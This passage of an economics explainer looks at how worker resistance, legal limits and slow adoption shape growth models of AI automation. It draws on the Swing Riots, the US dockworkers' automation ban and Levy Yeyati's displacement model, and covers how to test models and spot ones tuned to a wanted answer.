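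### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830–32

The best evidence that displacement causes resistance comes from English farming. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-driven threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold. In the Swing Riots, which began in August 1830, labourers across 45 counties took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest. The army put the riots down, and courts passed 252 death sentences.

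Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the rest. Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots after controlling for population, occupations and distance from the first riot.

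Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, which would hide part of the effect. The researchers therefore used differences in soil to estimate it. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, though these parishes had not been noticeably calmer before. The researchers estimate that each additional recorded machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

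That figure overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If advertisements missed eight in nine machines everywhere, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The evidence that the machines increased rioting is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. Caprettini and Voth regard this comparison as suggestive because it doesn't use the soil method. If it is right, resistance depends on how many people stay out of work as well as how many lose their jobs.

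A feedback loop also requires that resistance slows adoption, and the evidence for that is thinner. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the 2020 article, reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The main text of the 2020 article omits this result, but it does cite one Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough.

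### A ban on fully automated ports

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have limited automation by contract. Their 2018 agreement prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, which the union defines as "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive. It allowed semi-automated equipment once both sides had agreed on staffing. When the agreement expired in 2024, 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, and the two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025.

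The new agreement keeps the ban, according to the union's account in Supply Chain Dive. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* adds that workers won guaranteed jobs wherever employers introduce partial automation. In return, ports got more freedom to modernise, an anonymous source told Fortune (2025). Nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved the deal, and top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63, according to a second report by Fortune (2025). FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that the deal covers 24,000 container workers in 14 ports.

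In a growth model, this ban is a cap on automation that ends on 30 September 2030, when USMX's *Master Contract* expires. The guaranteed jobs add to the cost of partial automation. The pay rise, by contrast, encourages automation, because equipment that replaces an hour of the best-paid work can cost up to $63 instead of $39 and still save money. Employers will therefore have a stronger reason to automate when the ban is next negotiated.

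The case also shows that unions can resist automation before it displaces workers, by banning a machine they expect to eliminate jobs. Dockworkers can do this because a strike closes the ports within hours. Freelance translators have already lost work to AI, but they can't cause comparable disruption by refusing to work.

### Rules, bills and proposals in 2026

Some efforts to limit AI at work have become law, such as the state rules on health insurers. Florida's bill on insurance denials failed, and so did the Utah medical board's campaign to suspend AI prescription refills.

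These efforts mainly concern the safety and fair treatment of patients. AI had displaced hardly any of the doctors or insurance staff involved, so a model in which resistance depends only on displacement would have predicted none of these efforts. The model also needs a constant level of resistance, which the legal limits in the previous section can supply. Some states are also loosening their rules, so counting only new restrictions overstates the net change.

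*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a more general limit. It models a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by waiting. The company can't reverse an expansion, and it either gains more than society does if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly. The paper proves that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In a growth model, this would be an upper limit on the yearly increase in the realised automation share. The theory describes what a good regulator would do but leaves out voters and displaced workers, and no government has adopted the proposal.

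### The same automation at two speeds

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, gives a separate reason to care about speed. In this model AI eventually takes over 35% of all labour tasks, following the usual S-curve from a point where it has already taken over a tenth of them. If a is the share of those eligible tasks that AI performs, the share of the workforce it displaces each year is

$$\Phi=0.35\,\kappa\,a(1-a)$$

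which peaks at 0.35κ/4 when a is 50%. A higher κ brings the same job losses closer together.

Displaced workers then have to retrain and find new jobs. The number who succeed each year is

$$M=Z\left(1-e^{-r_0U/Z}\right)$$

where U is the number waiting and Z is the most that the retraining system can return to work in a year. With hardly anyone waiting, each person finishes at a rate r<sub>0</sub> of 1.26 a year, or in about ten months on average. If the queue equals one year's capacity, the average wait is about 17 months, and if it equals three years' capacity, about three years. Levy Yeyati's reference case sets Z at 2.625% of the workforce a year, exactly the peak of displacement on the slower path.

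| | Slow adoption (κ = 0.3) | Fast adoption (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of eligible tasks | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force persistently | 8% | 26% |
| The same people as a share of the workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

On the fast path, displacement exceeds the system's full capacity for the first 4.6 years. AI displaces 28.6% of the workforce in that time, but the system can return at most 12.1% to work, so at least 16.5% are still waiting or have given up. Workers leave the queue when an alternative, such as a disability benefit or retirement, becomes worth more to them than staying. Staying becomes less attractive when the queue is long and when many retrained people looking for work at once push down wages.

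Levy Yeyati chose the 8% to match a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers, so only the 26% is a result, and it depends on a capacity that nobody has measured. With half the capacity, the shares are 24% and 45%. The main federal retraining programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, far below 2.6% of the US workforce, though most people find new jobs without the programme.

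Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. By Levy Yeyati's accounting, these gains outweigh the extra losses in market output if AI's remaining gain in labour productivity is at least 12.0%. Including the value of time to people who have stopped working lowers the threshold to 7.2%. Compute-based models forecast gains many times larger, so faster adoption would nearly always pass this test in those models. But displaced workers may receive none of the gains, and they can object however large the total is.

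The model covers queues for retraining but leaves out politics, including voting, strikes and lobbying. κ stays at the value the user chose, even when a quarter of displaced workers drop out.

### Adding the feedback

A modeler can add resistance to Levy Yeyati's equations by letting displacement reduce the adoption speed:

$$\kappa(t)=\frac{\kappa_0}{1+\Phi(t)/\Phi_h}$$

Here κ<sub>0</sub> is the speed without this resistance, and Φ<sub>h</sub> is the yearly displacement at which resistance halves it. A low Φ<sub>h</sub> means strong resistance. Since displacement itself depends on κ, the two settle at

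$$\Phi=\frac{\Phi_h}{2}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{4\Phi_0}{\Phi_h}}-1\right)$$

where Φ<sub>0</sub> is what displacement would have been without resistance.

Suppose, for illustration, that Φ<sub>h</sub> is 3% of the workforce a year. Halfway along the fast path, AI would displace 8.75% a year if nobody resisted. Resistance to this displacement would cut κ from 1 to 0.26 and displacement to 2.2%. Resistance would then weaken, raising κ to 0.57 and displacement to 5.0%. The adjustments get smaller until κ settles at 0.44 and displacement at 3.8%. On the slow path, resistance to displacement of 2.6% would first cut κ from 0.3 to 0.16 and displacement to 1.4%. After the same process, κ settles at 0.19 and displacement at 1.7%.

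The next table gives the number of years from 10% to 90% adoption, with peak yearly displacement in brackets.

| Displacement that halves adoption speed (Φ<sub>h</sub>) | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 14.6 (2.6%) | 4.4 (8.75%) |
| 10% of the workforce a year | 17 (2.2%) | 6.3 (5.6%) |
| 3% | 21 (1.7%) | 8.9 (3.8%) |
| 1% | 29 (1.2%) | 13 (2.5%) |

Resistance lengthens the fast transition proportionally more than the slow one. At a Φ<sub>h</sub> of 3%, the fast transition takes twice as long and the slow one takes 44% longer. AI takes over the same 35% of tasks in every row, because this kind of resistance only delays adoption.

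The result is very different if a ban takes effect above some level of displacement, because faster AI progress can then lead to less automation in the end. Suppose voters stop all further automation once AI displaces more than 5% of the workforce in a year. On the slow path, displacement never exceeds that rate, so AI eventually performs all the eligible tasks, which make up 35% of the total. On the fast path, displacement exceeds that rate when AI has taken over only 17% of the eligible tasks, or 6% of all tasks.

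This result requires voters to act quickly, since the fast path reaches 5% displacement about eight months after the model starts. If the ban took three years to pass, AI would by then perform 28% of all tasks, and most of the people the ban was meant to protect would already have lost their jobs. The smooth version has the same weakness, because it assumes resistance responds immediately. Legislative delay weakens the feedback more when AI spreads faster. In three years, unrestrained adoption goes from 50% to 95% of eligible tasks on the fast path, but only from 50% to 71% on the slow one.

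A speed limit could be gentler than either. If a regulator held displacement at 2.625% a year, fast AI would go from 10% to 90% of eligible tasks in 10.7 years. That is four years sooner than on the slow path, with the same peak rate, because displacement would stay at the limit throughout instead of rising to it and then falling.

The feedback also creates a problem for *GATE*'s planner, who would hold back automation to avoid provoking resistance if they knew the equation. A real insurer has no such reason, because its own layoffs barely change national politics and its rivals share the consequences. Levy Yeyati finds a similar externality in retraining, where one more displaced worker at the peak costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. To represent real firms, a modeler should have the planner take κ's path as given, then recalculate that path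 from the resulting automation and repeat until the assumed and recalculated paths match.

### Compensation and rivalry

Compensation can weaken resistance. If a government fully compensated half of all displaced workers and they stopped resisting, Φ<sub>h</sub> would double from 3% to 6%. The fast transition would then take 7.2 years instead of 8.9, but peak displacement would rise from 3.8% to 4.8%. Successful compensation would therefore put more people in the retraining queue at once, unless the government also added places.

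Workers may not believe a government's offer to compensate them for accepting automation. They can bargain while they are still able to stop it, but afterwards the government can cut the payments. Krusell and Rios-Rull assume that voters can't arrange such transfers at all, partly because governments can't commit to them, and they acknowledge that allowing transfers might overturn their results. The dockworkers accepted a large pay rise and still insisted on the ban, so a modeler would need better evidence to assume that money alone would remove resistance.

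Rivalry between countries could raise Φ<sub>h</sub> too. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that rulers are less likely to block technology when falling behind exposes them to invasion, and that defeat in the Crimean War changed Russia's attitude to industry. Their model also predicts that blocking is most likely when rulers are fairly secure but still afraid of losing power, because rulers who face strong competition innovate to keep their jobs and those who face almost none have little to fear.

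A government worried about another country's weapons has a strong reason to protect AI research, but a much weaker one to let software settle insurance claims. Rivalry between countries might therefore keep adoption fast in AI companies while resistance slows it elsewhere. Workers can also lose their jobs to automation abroad, if foreign firms use AI to take customers from domestic ones. A ban on local automation would not prevent those losses.

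### Why the strength of resistance is unknown

No good estimate of Φ<sub>h</sub> exists. The English study measures riots per machine, and there is no established way to convert that into a change in κ. Farm labourers in 1830 also had neither the vote nor effective unions, so they used methods that modern workers seldom need. The port contract shows what one well-placed union could win, but it is only one case, and nobody knows how fast those ports would have automated without it.

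Adoption data can't settle the matter either, because fast AI with strong resistance can produce a similar adoption curve to slow AI with no resistance. In the table, the first takes 13 years and displaces at most 2.5% of the workforce a year, while the second takes 14.6 years and displaces at most 2.6%. Yet a better AI model or a generous compensation scheme would affect the two cases differently. Historical adoption speeds also reflect whatever resistance people put up at the time, so adding the full feedback to a κ estimated from past adoption would count some of that resistance twice.

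Estimating how resistance responds to automation would require data on places or occupations where AI displaced different numbers of workers for reasons unrelated to politics, just as heavy soil affected where farmers adopted threshing machines. It would also require records of how quickly employers there adopted AI afterwards. Displacement is still so small that researchers have little to measure, so a modeler can only try a wide range of values, including no resistance.

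## Running the frictions together and judging the result

Slow adoption and legal limits act on the same tasks, so a modeler can't estimate their effects separately and add them up. A small example shows how they combine. Let

$$a(t)=b(t)\times\min\{f(t),\,\ell(t)\}$$

Here a is the realised automation share, f is the capability share and ℓ is the share of tasks that AI can legally do. The adopted fraction, b, is the share of feasible and legal work that firms have handed over to AI.

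Suppose that in year 10 AI can do 80% of tasks and the law allows it to do 70%. Adoption, b, starts at 5% in year 0 and follows the standard S-curve. With an adoption speed κ of 0.3, b reaches 51% by year 10 and AI performs 36% of all tasks. With κ = 1, b is almost 100% and AI performs 70%.

Taking the smaller of f and ℓ assumes that the tasks closed to AI by law are also the hardest ones for AI. If the closed tasks were spread evenly across all levels of difficulty, only 56% of tasks would be both feasible and legal at year 10.

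### Year 10 and year 20

Applying the ceiling formula for reserved tasks to all the tasks that people still do gives the greatest possible rise in effective labour. The figures below are multiples of effective labour without AI. They use *GATE*'s default substitution parameter, ρ = −0.65, and assume unlimited digital labour and workers who move freely.

| Year 10 | Realised share | Effective labour | Output, capital fixed | Output, capital growing |
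|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption, legal limit | 36% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Fast adoption, legal limit | 70% | 21 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Slow adoption, no legal limit | 41% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| No friction | 80% | 59 | 14 | 29 |

Automating 36% of tasks only triples effective labour because the other 64% limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of them.

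With capital fixed, output grows in proportion to effective labour raised to the power of 0.65. It rises by the full 3.1, 21 or 59 times only once capital has grown by the same factor, which takes decades if the economy keeps investing the same share of its output. The last column assumes that this share stays constant, that 6.5% of capital wears out each year, and that the share of tasks AI could do starts at 65% in year 0 and rises by 1.5 percentage points a year. By year 10, new capital has added little to output in the slow economy, where most of the automation is recent. A real economy would probably invest a larger share when returns were this high, so output would catch up sooner.

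By year 20, AI can do 95% of tasks, but the law still leaves only 70% open.

| Year 20 | Realised share | Effective labour | Output, capital fixed | Output, capital growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption, legal limit | 67% | 16 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Fast adoption, legal limit | 70% | 21 | 7.3 | 15 |
| Slow adoption, no legal limit | 91% | 420 | 51 | 130 |
| No friction | 95% | 2,000 | 140 | 670 |

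The effect of slow adoption fades. With the legal limit in place, the fast-adopting economy has 6.8 times as much effective labour as the slow-adopting one at year 10, but only 1.3 times as much at year 20. Output takes longer to converge. With capital growing, the fast economy still produces 1.6 times as much at year 20, because the slow economy had less to invest during the first decade.

The law's effect grows over time because, as AI improves, it can do more of the tasks that the law bars it from doing. At year 10, effective labour without frictions is 2.8 times its level under fast adoption with the legal limit, and by year 20 it is 94 times that level.

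Each friction also reduces the effect of removing the other. At year 10, lifting the legal limit raises effective labour by 24% if adoption is slow, but 2.8-fold if it is fast. A modeler who tested the legal limit only in a slow-adopting economy would greatly underestimate its potential effect.

### Counting the same delay twice

The example treats κ and the legal limit as separate, but the data used to estimate κ may already reflect the limit. Suppose firms adopt AI with κ = 0.5 in the 70% of tasks where the law allows it. Starting from 5% of those tasks, AI performs 62% of all tasks after ten years. A modeler who fits an S-curve to the share of all tasks, with no ceiling, gets a κ of 0.38, which is lower because it reflects the tasks closed to AI. If the modeler then adds the 70% limit, the model counts those closed tasks twice. It predicts a realised share of 49% instead of 62%, and the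 greatest possible effective labour falls from 12 times its original level to 5.6 times.

The time firms spend building intangible capital can cause the same problem, depending on what the adoption data measure. If the data record when an insurer bought an AI system, the time it spends reorganising comes afterwards, and the model should include it separately. If they record the share of claims that AI settles, the adoption curve already includes that time.

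Estimates of ρ can contain frictions too. Economists usually derive it from σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. The conversion is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

*GATE*'s default comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run value of σ between 0.45 and 0.87.

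Firms can't easily replace workers with machines in the short run, because they have to order equipment, install it and train staff. Data dominated by short-run changes therefore make capital and labour look like poor substitutes. *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2017) found that standard methods, which don't filter out temporary changes, give estimates of σ that are 40% to 70% too low. An earlier draft, *A Low-Pass Filtered Panel Model*, also found that the estimate falls as the period shortens from eight years to two. A growth model that combines a short-run σ with an adoption lag includes part of the delay twice.

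Another kind of double counting overstates AI's effect. When machines become cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The measured elasticity of substitution between capital and labour includes this switching, so it is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. *GATE* uses the capital–labour figure for tasks and then models automation separately, which counts some of the benefit of automation twice. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3.

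The published averages don't settle the matter. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the capital–labour elasticity, with a mean of 0.9. Correcting for journals' preference for certain results lowered the mean to 0.5, and giving more weight to better methods lowered it further to 0.3. The next table shows the maximum effective labour at year 10 for three values of σ.

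| σ | ρ | Slow adoption, legal limit | Fast adoption, legal limit | No friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 0.61 (*GATE*'s default) | −0.65 | 3.1 | 21 | 59 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 86 | 166,000 | 9.8 million |

When σ is 0.9, the formula doesn't give a useful limit, because no economy could supply enough digital labour to approach it. In an economy with the legal limit, the choice of σ between 0.3 and 0.61 matters less than the adoption speed.

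Some models need no added adoption lag. Jones and Tonetti calibrate theirs to the share of tasks that machines actually performed, which they put at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got these shares by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and call the measurement heroic. Whatever their accuracy, the shares describe tasks already automated in production, so the resulting automation rate includes past delays. Such a model needs an added lag only to the extent that AI will spread more slowly than earlier machines did.

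A friction should therefore have its own equation only if something in the model can change it without changing the other frictions, and the modeler can remove its effect from the data used for the others. Otherwise, it should stay inside κ.

Legal limits pass both tests. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule without changing how firms reorganise, and a modeler can estimate κ from open tasks alone. Intangible capital passes the first test, since firms can choose to spend more on it. It seldom passes the second, because few data sets separate building new processes from deciding to adopt, so it should usually stay inside κ. A modeler who wants to study that spending needs to estimate κ from firms that have already reorganised. Political resistance also fails the second test, so only resistance beyond the historical level needs a separate term.

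By this rule, the slow case in the example is probably too slow. A κ of 0.3 is at the fast end of the range for past technologies, but those technologies also faced legal barriers, and the example applies the full 70% limit on top of that.

### Tests for a model with frictions

Modelers should choose the range for each parameter before they see its effect on growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a procedure that would work here. For several uncertain parameters, it takes lower and upper bounds from the literature, assumes a normal distribution around the baseline value, and runs the model at the 2.5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 97.5th percentiles. Bounds from the literature can still be wrong, but they give the modeler less freedom to pick a convenient value.

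The range of possible values for adoption speed, κ, is wide and needs narrowing. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits an S-curve to nine years of McKinsey survey data on company use of AI and gets 0.25, but the fit is poor. An eightfold rise in a single year gives an upper figure of about 2.1. The paper uses 0.85 for its leading region, because AI agents should spread faster than AI in general but more slowly than that peak. In the example, a κ of 0.25 allows effective labour to rise 2.3-fold by year 10, while 0.85 and 2.1 both allow about 21-fold. The year-10 result therefore depends heavily on the choice between 0.25 and 0.85, and higher values make almost no difference.

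Even well-chosen ranges may no longer hold after the change the model describes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that AI may alter what a firm is and how it produces value, while the model's parameters come from before that change. It recommends relying more on the order of results than on their size. In the example, the order is the same whether σ is 0.3 or 0.61, though the multiples differ greatly. Faster adoption adds more than lifting the legal limit at year 10 and less at year 20.

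The model should predict adoption and investment as well as output, because matching output is a weak test. Jones and Tonetti ran their model under three assumptions: 3% of tasks are never automated, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, or every task is eventually automated. Growth becomes explosive in the third case, but in the version based on the whole private business sector, income per person is indistinguishable across the three cases for about 75 years. GDP data would therefore distinguish between them too late to be useful.

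Adoption data arrive much sooner. In the example, the adopted fraction after two years is 9% with slow adoption and 28% with fast adoption, and after four years it is 15% and 74%. A model can also be checked against company accounts. Yu and colleagues found that the share of S&P 500 firms adopting AI had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with little effect on the adopters' capital spending. A model in which adopters must buy a lot of new equipment before they can use AI would get at least one of these results wrong. The model should also roughly match actual investment by the companies that build data centres, which it won't do if its planner ignores the adoption lag.

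Prices could give even earlier evidence, because they reflect what investors expect. *GATE* doesn't calculate wages or interest rates, but its paper suggests a market version that would, partly so that modelers could check the model sooner.

Modelers should vary one friction at a time to find out what drives a result. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) does this for a simulated economy of many separate firms and households. The paper changes one parameter at a time and sets a precision target in advance, so that random variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect. Unemployment responded most and GDP growth responded less, so looking only at growth would have missed much of what the parameters did.

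Frictions can hide each other, so the modeler should test them in two rounds, first starting with every friction on and removing each in turn, then starting with every friction off and adding each in turn. If a friction matters in only one round, its effect depends on the other frictions, and the modeler should report the results from both rounds.

The timing of growth and the level of output need to be reported separately, because the economy that is growing faster can be the poorer one. In the second decade of the example, with the legal limit in place and capital growing, the slow economy grows by about 16% a year and the fast one by 3%. But the fast economy boomed earlier, growing by over 60% in its fourth year, and is still much richer at year 20. The slow economy's growth never reaches 20% a year. A useful report would give the date when output first doubles, the peak growth rate, and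 the level of output at a few fixed dates.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) calculates when AI could replace nearly all labour tasks and when adoption reaches that level, and reports the difference as the adoption lag. This number combines organisational delay with the wait for AI to become profitable, so it shows the size of the lag but not which obstacle to remove.

Finally, the modeler should say in advance which result would count against the model. For κ = 0.3, an adopted fraction above 20% after two years would be strong evidence that adoption is faster. The prediction could also fail later if κ rises in the years after a large jump in capability. Such a rise should occur if highly capable AI speeds its own adoption, as supporters of the "rapid diffusion" position described by Sarma and colleagues expect. A constant κ across several such jumps would count against that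 view.

The legal limit is harder to refute. If adoption is slow, AI performs 10% of all tasks at year 4 with the limit and 11% without it, and the gap is still only five percentage points at year 10. Those gaps are too small to detect the limit from total adoption early on. A better test is to compare tasks of similar difficulty, some legally reserved for humans and some open to AI. If AI spread equally fast in both groups, the legal limit in the model would be wrong.

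### Signs of a model tuned to a wanted answer

A modeler can produce almost any result using only defensible numbers. Both columns below describe year 10, as before, with AI able to do 80% of tasks and 70% of tasks legally open, but they use different values for everything else.

| Choice | Towards slow growth | Towards fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption speed (κ) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Tasks the law closes | Easy and hard alike | Only the hardest |
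| σ between tasks | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Displaced workers | Never change task | Move freely |
| Greatest output, capital fixed | 7% higher | Almost 400 times higher |

Each value of κ and σ comes from a source named above, and *GATE* includes both settings for workers. But every choice in a column moves growth in the same direction, which is a warning sign, because a modeler with no preferred answer would expect some of the best estimates to raise growth and others to lower it.

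Models tuned towards slow growth often have overlapping frictions, such as a historical lag with licensing and reorganisation added on top. They also tend to keep frictions fixed, so the law never changes, firms never get better at adopting, and nobody works on the remaining bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti on the last point, because their model lets new ideas improve every task by the same general process. In practice, companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold output back. The paper also questions whether relationships fitted to more than forty years of data will hold when AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose their experiments.

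Assumptions about what displaced workers do can greatly change the estimated effect of AI on output. In a preliminary exercise, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI performs half of all paid labour, equivalent to a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, and find that output rises by only 18%. This calculation holds the work done on every other task fixed. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48% under otherwise identical assumptions.

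Their full model can also produce explosive growth, however. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines improve as fast as they have across private business. But if they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti publish both results, with the same σ, so readers can see that the pace of improvement makes the difference.

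In a model tuned towards fast growth, the frictions tend to disappear just before they would matter, as two of *GATE*'s optional ones do. Such a model may also assume full automation. *GATE* does, reasonably, because its purpose is to study the transition to AI that can do everything, but a user can't then cite it as evidence that full automation will happen. A third sign of this tuning is that the model sets the adopted fraction to the share of people who have tried a chatbot, which is far higher than the share of work that AI does.

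It also helps to know whether a modeler made these choices before or after seeing the results. Potlogea and Ho added *GATE*'s optional frictions after seeing how aggressive its results were, but they said so and published results with and without the frictions. Readers should be more suspicious of a paper that shows only the final version, particularly if its growth rate is close to the historical 2% or just above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Publishing the discarded runs would let readers see which friction moved the growth rate there.
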